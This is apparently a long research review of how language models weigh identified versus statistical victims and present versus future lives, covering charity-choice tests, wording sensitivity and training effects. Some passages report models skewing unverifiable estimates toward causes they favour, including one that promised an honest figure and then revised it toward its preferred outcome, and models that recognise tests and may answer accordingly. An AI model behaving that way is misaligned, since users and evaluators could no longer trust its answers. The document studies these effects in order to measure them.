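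None of these studies of models compares lives saved at different dates, and nobody seems to have put Cropper's question to language models systematically. Researchers could easily do so, varying the number of lives and the delay and swapping the order of the programmes. Some versions could state that both programmes are certain to work and that no new technology will save the later victims, to help separate pure time preference from doubts about the future. Asking the same models about money over the same delays would show whether their patience with money predicts their choices about lives.

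The result is hard to guess because models were probably trained on text that supports opposite answers. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a ban on asbestos, it discounted the costs but counted all lives equally, regardless of when they would be saved. Government budget analysts criticised this, and in 1991 a federal appeals court cited this method as one reason for overturning the ban. A model that had learned the agency's method would treat one life in 100 years as equal to one life today, while a model that had learned to discount lives at 3 percent a year would treat about nineteen lives in 100 years as equal to one today.

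## What do models choose when present people compete with future ones?

There is no direct test of lives now against lives later, so the best evidence comes from choices between whole causes, such as malaria nets and protection from asteroids. These choices show what models tend to recommend, but the causes differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why.

### Charities for the present and the future

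*Story Imprinting* (2026), a September paper about how fictional characters influence chatbots, has the most direct test. It uses 24 pairs of invented charities. One charity in each pair helps people now, such as the Malaria Bednet Initiative or the Cleft Palate Surgery Fund. The other guards against large risks, such as the Pathogen Surveillance Foundation or the Asteroid Detection Alliance. In the prompt, a user who wants to donate to one of the two asks for an honest opinion as a one-letter answer.

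The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer, A or B, and showed every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for one letter. The future-focused charity's average probability was 16.3 percent for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and 13.1 percent for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model.

Both models clearly favoured the charities that help people in the present, but not necessarily because those people are alive now. In each pair, the present charity has measurable results, while the future one has uncertain or distant results. For example, the description of the bednet charity cites independent estimates that it saves about one child for every several thousand dollars. The description of pathogen surveillance includes no estimate of how many lives it could save, and notes that its effectiveness depends on whether dangerous pathogens emerge in the coming decades.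 A donor who valued present and future lives equally could easily choose the bednets.

The choice has even less to do with identification. Nobody can say which children would have died without a bednet, a vaccine or clean water, so these charities mostly save statistical victims. Patients waiting for cleft palate surgery are particular people, but the donor doesn't read about any of them. Some of the future-focused charities, such as those for antibiotic resistance and pandemic preparedness, would also protect many people alive today.

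The researchers also asked GPT-4.1 each of 16 open questions a hundred times and used the same model to classify the answers. GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused side in 25.2 percent of them. Many of the other answers combined the two positions or did not choose between them.

Three of the questions are about the moral standing of future people, such as whether they matter as much as people alive now. Five are mainly about uncertainty, such as whether anyone can predict the distant future well enough to base decisions on it. Others are about careers, donations, democracy, and whether longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future should be a top moral priority) is a real advance in philosophy. A model could rate a death in 2126 as exactly as bad as a death today and still give the present-focused answer to most of these questions, on the grounds that people probably can't do much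 about 2126.

People seem to lean the same way. In two survey samples described in *older people may place less moral value on the far future*, 47 to 61 percent of respondents thought putting present people first was more important than treating future people as equals, and 18 to 34 percent thought the reverse. These figures can't be compared with the models' 16 or 25 percent because the questions were different.

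### Six thousand stories

The researchers then tried to change the models' views with fiction. They used another model to write 6,000 short stories. In each story, one character defends a moral position while another asks questions and sometimes pushes back. Half of the advocates argue that future people matter as much as present people, and that reducing long-term risks to civilisation should be among our highest priorities. The other half argue that people alive now come first, because their problems are concrete and long-term forecasts are unreliable. Each story also links its advocate to a university through a small detail, such as a sweatshirt or a mug. Some of the universities are elite, such as Yale, and others are less famous, such as Wichita State.

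The researchers made three versions of this collection, which differed only in the names of the universities. Elite universities were paired with all the advocates for the future in one version and all the advocates for the present in another. In the third, the researchers assigned the universities at random. They trained GPT-4.1 to produce the stories on request, with four training runs for each version, and then repeated the charity choices and the open questions. They did the same with Kimi K2.6.

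The table shows the share of open answers that favoured the future and the average probability of choosing the future-focused charity.

| Training | GPT-4.1, open answers | GPT-4.1, charities | Kimi K2.6, open answers | Kimi K2.6, charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 13.1% |
| Universities at random | 27.5% | 69.2% | 61.3% | 63.4% |
| Elite advocates for the future | 54.8% | 71.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
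| Elite advocates for the present | 21.1% | 44.8% | 61.8% | 68.5% |

The paper is mainly about the last two rows, which suggest that characters from elite universities influence the models more. But the second row is better evidence of how firm the original preference was. Those stories gave both sides equal space and equally prestigious advocates, so there was no obvious reason for the models' preferences to change. Yet the probability of choosing the future-focused charity more than quadrupled in both models. Even when every elite character argued for the present, both models favoured the future-focused charities much more than they had before training.

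GPT-4.1 also favored different sides depending on the type of question. After the balanced stories, it almost always took a side on the open questions, and it took the present-focused side about seven times in ten. But when it had to recommend a charity, it chose the future-focused one with an average probability of 69 percent. Together, these answers do not seem to reflect a settled view.

It is unclear why balanced stories had such a one-sided effect. The researchers note that training on neutral stories also shifted a model's preferences in their experiment on spreadsheets and emotional support. But that shift was 7 points, from 36 to 43 percent, and this one was 53 points. Perhaps GPT-4.1 recommended well-evidenced health charities out of simple habit, and training on 3,000 stories that presented long-term risks as serious was enough to break it. Training the model on 6,000 stories about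 an unrelated subject would show how much the content mattered.

GPT-4.1's preference for present-focused charities was therefore not very firm. Still, the stories total several million words, and a person who read that much about a moral question might change their mind too. No user could do anything similar to a model in a conversation. The experiment is more relevant to developers, who might change a model's preference by accident if a large body of training text discusses the subject.

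Such an accident could affect the advice users receive. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that five leading models gave donation advice that matched their stated preferences between entities. They also refused more often to recommend donations to less-preferred entities.

### Money and careers

In an informal test in May 2026, ten configurations of seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI said where they would give money if they had some to give away, naming the causes themselves. Eight of the ten put cost-effective global health charities first, while GPT-5.4 put them second and Grok 4.1 fourth. Six configurations mentioned catastrophic risks from AI, but none put them first.

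The same ten configurations then answered a question about which jobs are morally best. This time seven ranked work on catastrophic AI risk first or second, counting ties, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked global health first.

The models seem to favour present people when asked about donations and future people when asked about careers, but these answers may be consistent. A donor can buy malaria nets at a known price, whereas work on AI risk may need skilled people more than another small donation. Choosing to work on AI risk also doesn't clearly favour future people, because someone who expects an AI catastrophe within ten years could choose that work entirely for the sake of people alive today.

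The answers also depended on the prompt more than the tester had expected. The tester's mother, who gives mostly to local and Catholic charities, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about money in her own words. Their answers drew less on effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good with limited money or time. Much of the difference came from using the free version of ChatGPT, which reasons less before answering. Small changes in wording also mattered, such as addressing the chatbot by name and asking what it would do with the money instead of where it would donate it.

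Other people tried prompts closer to what a real donor might write. In one, a parent had just taken a son to hospital, felt lucky compared with other parents, and asked how to help. Gemini's answers had nothing like the cost-effectiveness reasoning seen in the original test. Gemini may have been responding to an identified victim, since the prompt mentions a particular child, but a sensible adviser would also start with families of sick children because the parent was thinking about them. When Jewish or Muslim donors asked about religious giving, Claude still recommended some highly cost-effective global charities, though in only about one paragraph out of six.

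AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap* describes a project involving real money, in which a small group of AI agents raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Both are global health charities that mostly help statistical victims in the near future, much like the causes that eight of the ten configurations put first. But the group began with much older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a single project cannot show what models generally prefer.

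### Patience on a voter's behalf

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) set how much weight the future received, whereas the tests described above left that to the models. Four models voted on fifteen American policies on behalf of a hundred fictional voters, whose life stories GPT-4o had written. As a delegate, the model predicted how the voter would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the voter would be if the policy passed and if it failed, and the researchers counted a vote for whichever outcome scored higher overall.

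In one version, the model gave a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, from u₀ for the first to u₅ for the last. The researchers combined the scores as

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

If α is 1, all thirty years count equally. If α is 0.5, each period counts half as much as the one before, a discount rate of about 15 percent a year. In a simpler version, the model gave one short-term and one long-term score, and the researchers varied their weights.

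One of the fictional voters, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal health care for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and the lack of it at 75 and 50. As a trustee, Claude would therefore vote for universal health care only if the long term had more than half the weight. As a delegate, Claude predicted that Maria would vote against it.

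Margaret, another Republican, is in poor health. GPT-4o scored a government pension for her at 85 in the short term and 90 in the long term, compared with 50 and 40 without it. As a trustee, it would vote for the pension however it weighted the short and long term, but as a delegate it predicted that she would oppose it. The vote changed because the trustee considered what would be good for her instead of what she believes, not because it was more patient.

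When the models voted as trustees, with most of the weight on the long term, their votes on contested policies moved towards the positions they took when representing nobody. GPT-4o's agreement with its own position rose from 63 percent as a delegate to 83 percent as a trustee, and Claude Sonnet's rose from 57 to 72 percent. When the models represented Republican voters, average agreement across all four rose from 19 to 62 percent. On issues where experts largely agree, the votes mostly moved towards the experts' view. For example, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent.

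In the study, "long-term" refers to the later life of the same voter, so the study does not compare present people with future people. It also does not measure how patient the models are. But it does suggest a problem with asking a model to consider long-term interests. Estimating how well off someone will be in thirty years leaves more room for the model's own opinions than predicting how that person would vote tomorrow. Acting for people who are not born yet would leave even more room, because they have no opinions to compare with the model's answers.

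### How to separate the differences

No study so far has varied identification, date, number and certainty independently. Raiyan compared a named child with large numbers of statistical victims, all of them in danger now. In the charity pairs, the date, the certainty and the scale of the problem changed together, and neither side had an identified victim. In the May test, the models thought of their own options, so none of these factors was fixed. Fulay and colleagues varied the weight on later years, but always for one known voter. Mazeika and colleagues and Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the date precisely, but their questions were about money and involved no victims.

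A better experiment could start with the trapped child and change one thing at a time. In every prompt, the model would have $1 million to spend on one of two options. The first would always be to free a person who is trapped in a well today and will otherwise die, while the second would vary.

| Second option | Difference from the rescue | What the result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Free another child from another well today | None | Any preference comes from the order or wording |
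| Cover the wells before a storm this afternoon, when exactly one child would fall in and die, but nobody knows which | Identification | Choosing the rescue suggests an identifiable victim effect |
| Treat a particular patient now who would otherwise die in twenty years | Date | Choosing the rescue suggests temporal discounting |
| Free three children from another well today | Number | Choosing each option about half the time suggests scope insensitivity |
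| Try to free two children from another well today, with an even chance of saving both or neither | Certainty | Choosing the rescue suggests a dislike of risk |

None of the prompts should include a name, a face or a story, to keep vividness constant. The storm case also needs a second version in which people already know which child would fall. If a model favours the trapped child only when nobody knows who the other child is, identification is the likely cause. If it favours the trapped child in both versions, it may prefer rescue to prevention. The concentration of risk would still change along with identification, as it did for Alice and the other four women.

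A six-year-old patient who will die in twenty years loses less of a normal lifetime than a six-year-old who dies in the well today, so the trapped person in that row should be 26. The prompt should also state that the treatment is certain to work and that no later cure will exist. If a model still favours the person in the well, pure time preference becomes a much more likely explanation.

To measure how strong each preference is, researchers could raise the number of people the second option saves until the model switches. If the model chooses the trapped child and two unknown children in the storm equally often, it gives one identified victim as much weight as two statistical ones. But a model that ignores numbers, which the fourth row would reveal, might never switch, and its answers to the other questions would be hard to interpret.

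Researchers would also need to vary identity and timing together. Suppose a model treats one identified victim as equal to 1.5 statistical victims, and one death today as equal to two deaths in twenty years. If the two preferences are independent, it should treat one identified victim today as equal to three unknown people who will die in twenty years. If it treats that victim as equal to six, delay matters more when the victims are unknown, as the experiments on social distance would lead us to expect. If the number is only two, delay matters less for unknown victims, and discounting measured with identified patients would overstate how much the model neglects unknown future victims.

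Varying the victims' ages can help show whether a model gives future deaths less weight because they happen later or because the victims do not exist yet. People who will die in twenty years at 26 are alive today, while those who will die then at six are not yet born. If a model gave full weight to the first group and less to the second, after allowing for how it treats the same two ages in the present, that would mean it gives less weight to people who do not exist yet and has no general preference for earlier dates.

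Researchers would test the original example last, with covers that prevent an average of three deaths over thirty years. They could predict each model's choice from its earlier answers. If a model favours the trapped child more than they predicted, the most likely remaining cause is that the covers reduce a small risk spread over tens of thousands of children. Researchers could test that by changing the number of children who live near the wells while keeping the expected deaths at three.

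The five rows of the table need only 1,200 prompts for each model, with six numbers of lives, both orders of the options and twenty wordings. Some prompts should present a single option and ask how much money it should receive, to cover separate as well as joint evaluation. Others should come from an official who wants advice.

Running the experiment on GPT-4.1 before and after the balanced stories would also help explain why its choice of charities changed so much. If it chose the even chance of saving two children more often after the stories, but its answers about the patient stayed the same, then the stories changed how it treats uncertainty and not how much weight it gives to later deaths.

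## Do these tests measure anything stable?

The wells experiment needs twenty wordings and both orders because a model's moral answers can change when nothing morally important does. If a new wording flips as many answers one way as the other, the average over many scenarios hardly changes, and a larger test will measure it more precisely. But if the wording pushes most answers in one direction, the average is misleading, and repeating the test with that wording only makes it look more precise.

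### Saying who dies

The best-known dispute about wording concerns the exchange rates between lives that Mazeika and colleagues calculated for GPT-4o. Their prompts asked which state of the world the model would prefer, such as 600 Christians or 500 Muslims being saved from a terminal illness. A critic reran the published code, then changed the prompts to state what happens to the people not chosen. In one option, 600 Christians were saved and 500 Muslims died. In the other, 500 Muslims were saved and 600 Christians died.

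| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the ratios shrank a lot. The critic suspects that the model read the original prompts as a choice between two pieces of news. News that an American was saved from malaria also implies that an American caught it, which is rare and could signal an outbreak, so someone could prefer the same news from Nigeria without valuing Nigerian lives more.

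The study's first author replied that the prompts deliberately compared states of the world against an ordinary background. Prompts that specify the deaths describe different states, the author argued, so the answers need not match. The malaria example would not apply, on this view, because people everywhere get terminal illnesses. The author also reported that repeated runs gave nearly identical rates, and that adding "who would otherwise die" to the prompts barely changed the rates.

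Those replies show that the rates are repeatable under one kind of prompt. But the sizes of these ratios changed when the prompt stated more clearly who lives and who dies, and a claim about how much a model values different people's lives should hold under that change. The author agreed that the models have no single set of utilities, and reported that letting them reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1.

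The ratio could have fallen from 5.9 to 1.4 because the preference between religions weakened, or because the model became about five times more sensitive to the number of deaths. Stating the deaths puts both numbers into each option, which could easily lead the model to give them more weight. In that case, the original prompts exaggerated the model's scope insensitivity as well as its favouritism. Comparing the slopes under the two wordings would show whether the preference or the sensitivity changed.

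The name of a group can affect a model's answer as much as the rest of the sentence does. In a later set of exchange rates, Claude Haiku 4.5 placed the highest value on "undocumented immigrants" and the second lowest on "illegal aliens" among the groups in one comparison, although both phrases describe the same people. Tests of identification face a similar problem, since "a seven-year-old girl" and "food shortages" carry different associations regardless of the number of victims.

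### Labels, order and format

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study that had given models the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group or another. In the scenarios that compared a larger group with a smaller one, answering "Case 1" saved the larger group about three quarters of the time. The same answer also usually saved pets over humans and old people over young ones. A model that always answered "Case 1", whatever the scenario, would therefore have seemed to favor larger groups, pets and old people.

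When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed. They then balanced the scenarios and gave four models sixteen versions of each, with small changes to the labels, order, punctuation and phrasing. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the four, changed 19 percent of its answers when the two cases were swapped and 37 percent when only their labels were swapped. It gave the same answer to all sixteen versions in 12.6 percent of scenarios. The three smaller models did so in at most 1.3 percent.

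Agreement across sixteen versions is a hard test. A model that randomly changed one answer in ten for each new version would give the same answer to all sixteen only about a fifth of the time. The temperature was 0.6, so some answers would have changed even if the prompt had not.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models cannot reason morally about dilemmas. The results fit a milder conclusion at least as well, which is that the models had no stable preference in many of these choices. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent when the choice was between saving more people and fewer, or between humans and pets. The models were also very accurate when one option killed a group and the other spared it, so they could follow the instructions.

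*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 2,939 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models decided who was at fault in each dispute. The table shows how often their verdicts changed.

| Change to the prompt | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
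| None | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail added, removed or altered | 7.5% |
| The story retold from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt, which comes before the user's message | 22.5% |
| No instructions and no list of verdicts | 55.0% |

The first row is the most useful because it shows that trivial edits had no more effect than repeating the same question. Many moral tests of models have no such baseline.

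The last three rows probably overstate the effect of format. They come from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict, which included more borderline cases than the full set. The answers in the last row were also free text, which another model sorted into verdicts. Two people who sorted a sample of those answers agreed only 66 percent of the time.

Still, the models blamed the person telling the story less often when they received only the story, in 9 percent of cases compared with 38 percent when they had to give a verdict first. When they weren't asked to judge, they mostly offered support and practical advice. Someone who tells a chatbot about a sick child and a vaccination appeal might therefore get a different kind of answer than a model gives when forced to choose between A and B.

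Four reasoning models still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts between formats. Close cases changed most. Across the edits to the stories, verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for verdicts that blamed only the other person. This is a problem for any experiment that raises the number of lives until a model switches its choice, because the switch happens where the model is nearly indifferent and small changes in wording matter most.

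### Bad smells and terrified screams

Irrelevant text can also affect a model's choices. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages or pictures before moral questions. Their content was pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral, or unpleasant (such as a foul smell). In difficult dilemmas, the passages changed the probability of each action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In a set of everyday situations, the average change for one small model reached 48 points.

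Adding any passage, whatever its mood, caused most of the effect. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, one small Llama model was about 30 points less likely to choose the right action after an unpleasant passage than with no passage. But compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones produced a drop of at most 9 points in any model. Three of the four models had only three or four billion parameters, and GPT-4.1 was less sensitive. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details did not reliably help, and for some it made the effect larger.

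If a bad smell can change a moral answer, some of the response to a long, sad letter about a hungry child may have nothing to do with the child being identified. A simple control would be to put an equally sad story about something unrelated before the statistics. If donations rose just as much, the cause would be the mood or length of the text.

But some changes in a model's answer are reasonable. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas where breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. It then spelled out the benefit, described the victims' suffering ("terrified screams"), or made the victims the decision-maker's own family. Each change made nearly all the models more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

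Sauter and Schirmer averaged over three question formats, both orders and ten repetitions, so random variation cannot explain such a consistent shift in one direction. But every change gave only a reason to break the rule. A model that tends to choose whichever action has more said in its favour would produce the same result. A version with extra text in favour of keeping the rule would help exclude this explanation.

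The vivid descriptions are more relevant to identified victims than most of this research, because they didn't change the number of people in danger. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, vivid suffering also raised people's willingness to break the rule by 10.5 points, compared with 12.2 for family ties and 8.3 for an explicit benefit. The models, on average, responded most to the explicit benefit. A model can match people's answers to the original dilemmas but respond differently to the changes, so agreement with people on one version of a question is weak evidence that it shares their biases.

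### From answers to advice and actions

Stable preferences would matter little if they appeared only in questionnaires. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had five models choose between pairs of entities from a set of 72, then asked them in separate conversations which of two entities a user should donate to. The two resulting rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the amounts correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91.

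The first two questions are nearly the same, and the donation prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to follow their own preferences. The result is therefore better evidence of stability than of any effect on behaviour. Rankings can be stable despite the unstable answers that Oh and Demberg found, because each entity's place depended on about 355 comparisons, and a few dozen changed answers would hardly move it.

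The models' preferences had much less effect on their work. In one test, the models helped a user answer reading questions in a competition where correct answers would win money for one of the entities. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the entity, but the gap between the most and least preferred was under one percentage point. One model tended to be less accurate when it preferred the entity, and two showed no clear pattern. Web research and hacking tasks showed no effect, but these tests covered only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

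*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a similar test with more open-ended work. The model wrote a translation or an incident report for a contest, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The main finding was that the model's preferences among outcomes did not act as incentives. As a check, the test also kept the outcome the same and told the model in one version to try as hard as it could. Without a check like this, a failure to find any effect might only mean that the judges could not detect extra effort.

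Reading questions have right answers, so a model's preferences have little room to affect its responses. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates that nobody can easily check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Other prompts reversed the two causes. An unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause half the time. Those of Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 percent of the time, and those of GPT-5.6 about 58 percent.

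In one case, a bet would help a good cause only if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate under 40 million. The model started at 54 million, described the bet as an attempt to manipulate its answer, and promised an honest estimate. It then kept revising its figures until it reached 36 million. Preferences can affect a model's work when the task leaves room for judgment. But the size of the bias does not measure moral importance, because it was about as large when the only stake was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked.

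A model's choices when asked alone may also differ from the advice it gives in a conversation. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Average donations were £25.8 among people who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, £28.3 among those who discussed it with another participant, and £30.4 among those who discussed it with nobody. The differences were not statistically significant.

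The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since its results are compatible with the chatbot lowering donations by up to about £10 compared with no advice. It also did not vary the charity or the victims, and a chatbot might influence where people give more than how much they give.

When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly about the decision, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts, whether they addressed it as a participant or as an adviser. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested £36.7 on average, almost the same as human advisers. It also affirmed the user's plan in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. The model therefore appeared much more generous in a one-question test than in conversation. Nearly all the evidence on how models treat identified victims, numbers and delay comes from one-question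 tests.

### When a model recognises the test

A test that copies a famous study has another problem, because descriptions of the study may be in the model's training data. A model that recognises the letter about Rokia could repeat the textbook result and give her more, or it could follow the textbook's advice and treat the two appeals equally, much as Small and colleagues' participants did after their short lesson. Some models might do one and some the other, which would produce the mixture of positive and negative effects that Raiyan found, even if no model favoured either kind of victim apart from this recognition. Nobody seems to have measured how much recognition contributes to the results of these donation experiments. Bose's conformity results suggest that it could contribute a lot, since disguising the task nearly removed the effect in one model.

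Recent models also often identify scenarios as likely tests, even when the scenarios are new. A model might then give the answer the tester seems likely to approve of, choosing the well covers if the test seems to be about bias or the trapped child if it seems to be about compassion.

Betley and colleagues tested the effect of suspicion by adding a note that the prompt was part of an evaluation. On average, the note reduced the bias towards the good cause. Without the note, Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned being tested in only about 5 percent of its full reasoning traces. That figure leaves out any suspicion the model did not write down, so it may understate how often the model doubted that the scenario was real. Most models recognised the bet as an attempt to influence them, and many were biased anyway.

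A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the comparison between an identified child and statistical victims only if it changes the two answers by different amounts. This could happen when one version looks more like a test than the other. The letter about Rokia is probably more recognisable than a page of statistics about drought, and a prompt that asks for a choice between rescuing a trapped child and covering wells looks much more like an ethics exam than an ordinary charity appeal does. So a model that favours the child in separate evaluation but not in joint evaluation may be comparing the options, as people do, or it may have recognised the test.

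### What a sound test needs

The scenarios should be new. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose disputes from early 2025 to reduce the chance that their models had seen them in training. For donations, running a new appeal alongside the original letter about Rokia would show how much the famous wording matters. Running some prompts with a note that they are a test, and some without, would give a rough idea of how suspicion of being tested affects the answers.

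Researchers should present every choice in both orders and publish the results for each order, because the combined results can't distinguish a model that always picks the first option from one that picks at random. Both would choose the identified victim about half the time.

Testing several wordings is more informative than repeating one many times. Some wordings should state what happens to the people not chosen, and a few prompts should be repeated exactly to show how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. Suppose a model switches from the trapped child to the covers at three lives under one wording and at twelve under another. Researchers should report a range of three to twelve, because an average of seven and a half would suggest a precision that the model does not have.

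The test should include both separate and joint evaluation, and every prompt should state the cost and the number of people helped. The separate-evaluation prompts should look like ordinary requests from an official or a donor.

At least one task should have consequences beyond the answer itself. The giraffe question could be adapted for this. A user could ask for an estimate of the number of windows in Lisbon and mention that money will go to rescuing a particular child if the estimate is above the threshold, or to protecting one unknown child who would otherwise die if it is below. Half the prompts would reverse the two. The user never asks which child matters more, but a model that favours identified victims should give an estimate that helps the identified child more than half the time. Another version could be a conversation with a donor who already leans towards one of the appeals,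 to test whether the user's preference changes the model's.

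## Where do the patterns come from, and what changes them?

If a model still favours an identified victim after researchers have controlled for wording and order, it must have learned to do so during training. The preference probably comes from the pretraining text, which includes many appeals built around one person's story. Later training on human ratings could strengthen or weaken this preference, and so could the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

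The larger Llama 3 base model gives some support to the first explanation. Without any instruction tuning, it gave more to the named child than to the famine victims in Raiyan's experiment 1. But most of its answers seem to come from repeating only four versions of each description, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A direct test would be to train two small models on the same text, with the fundraising appeals removed for one of them. The experiment with 6,000 short stories at least shows that new training text can change which charities a model recommends.

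### Before and after tuning

Raiyan argues that training on human ratings makes the effect larger, because raters reward warm and sympathetic answers. The main evidence is a comparison of Llama 3 70B before and after instruction tuning. The standard deviations in the table are calculated from the gap and *d*.

| Llama 3 70B | Named child | Statistics | Gap | Standard deviation | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
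| Base model | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | $1.83 | 0.47 |
| Instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | $0.72 | 1.38 |

Although *d* nearly tripled, the gap grew by only 13 cents. *d* increased mostly because the tuned model's answers varied less. If they had varied as much as the base model's, *d* would have been about 0.54. At a temperature of 0.7, the only setting for which Raiyan reports both versions separately, the gap was 75 cents before tuning and 80 cents after. The tuned model gave every child the maximum of $5, so a higher limit might have revealed a larger gap.

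The clearest change is that the tuned model gave $1.89 more to the child and $1.76 more to the statistical victims. Raters who like kind answers could produce this increase in generosity without making the model favour identified victims more than before.

Even a large change in the gap would not show that human ratings caused it. As Raiyan acknowledges, the two versions may differ in other ways, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of ratings from the effect of example answers. Base models often fail to answer in the required format, so the answers Raiyan could use may not be typical.

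The smaller Llama 3 models can't serve as a second pair for comparison, because the tuned version gave $5 every time and the base version produced too few readable answers. Other developers' tuning may have different effects. Among the tuned models in experiment 1, *d* ranged from −0.85 to 1.56, a much larger spread than the difference between the two versions of the larger Llama.

There is better evidence that tuning can create other moral biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave four models and 285 Americans 22 dilemmas. When following a moral rule conflicted with doing the most good, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and did so more often than people did. This preference for inaction is called omission bias.

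The models also tended to answer "no", even when rewording the question reversed what "no" meant. In dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the wording changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points. It changed the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the version tuned as a chatbot had both biases and the base model had neither. The third version, Centaur, which researchers had tuned on data from psychology experiments, also had neither. Centaur's result is important because a base model that answered partly at random would also seem unbiased. It shows that further training does not always produce these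 biases, so the cause is more likely to be something specific to training a chatbot.

Both biases could distort a test of how models treat identified victims, though neither concerns such victims. Suppose a council has set aside $1 million to rescue the trapped child and asks a chatbot whether to move the money to well covers. A chatbot with these biases might say no. It might also say no if the council had set the money aside for the covers and asked about moving it to the rescue. Either answer alone would look like a preference for one set of victims over the other.

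*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) attributes cognitive biases mainly to the original training text. The researchers finetuned different base models on several sets of instruction data, including each other's. Afterwards, the models' biases grouped much more by base model than by instruction data.

This result and that of Cheung and colleagues could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Swapping the data shows only how the effects of the two sets differ. Suppose one base model has an identifiable victim effect of 0.1 and another has 0.5, and tuning on either set adds 0.9. The tuned models will have effects of 1.0 and 1.4, still 0.4 apart, even though tuning accounts for most of the effect in both. Instruction data may also change a model differently than human ratings do.

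The way models treat identified victims could plausibly come from their training text, but there is little direct evidence for this. Tuning can clearly change a model's moral answers, but it is uncertain whether it usually makes models favour identified victims more.

### Reasoning before answering

Small and colleagues suggested that deliberation weakens people's sympathy for a single child. If models respond the same way, asking them to reason should reduce the effect. Raiyan tested this in experiment 6, which collected 8,238 answers under four different instructions.

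| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| Reason about the victims' feelings and suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Reason about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary chain of thought nearly tripled the effect, while instructing the models to reason about lives per dollar removed it. That instruction raised donations to the child by 15 cents and donations to the statistical victims by 40 cents. In people, deliberate thought closed the gap by lowering donations to the child.

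Raiyan suggests that a model builds up sympathy when it reasons step by step, because each sentence reinforces the one before. Raiyan acknowledges that this explanation is untested, because testing it would require analyzing the reasoning itself.

A more basic problem is that the answer form asked for the donation first, as in experiment 8, so a model that went straight to the form chose an amount before writing any reasoning. Some models may have reasoned before filling in the form, but the published averages do not separate them from the others. The instructions could therefore have worked simply as hints about what to consider.

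The "ordinary" instruction was also less neutral than it sounds, because it asked models to consider the donation's impact, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money. Only Rokia's letter lists what a donation would provide, so thinking about impact could favour her without sympathy building up. A cleaner test would ask models only to reason step by step and then state their donation.

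Results also differed widely between models. With the ordinary instruction, *d* was 6.37 for Llama 3 70B Instruct, −1.10 for GPT-OSS-20B and zero for Granite 3.3 8B. Llama's value was so high mainly because it gave nearly every child $5 and its answers hardly varied.

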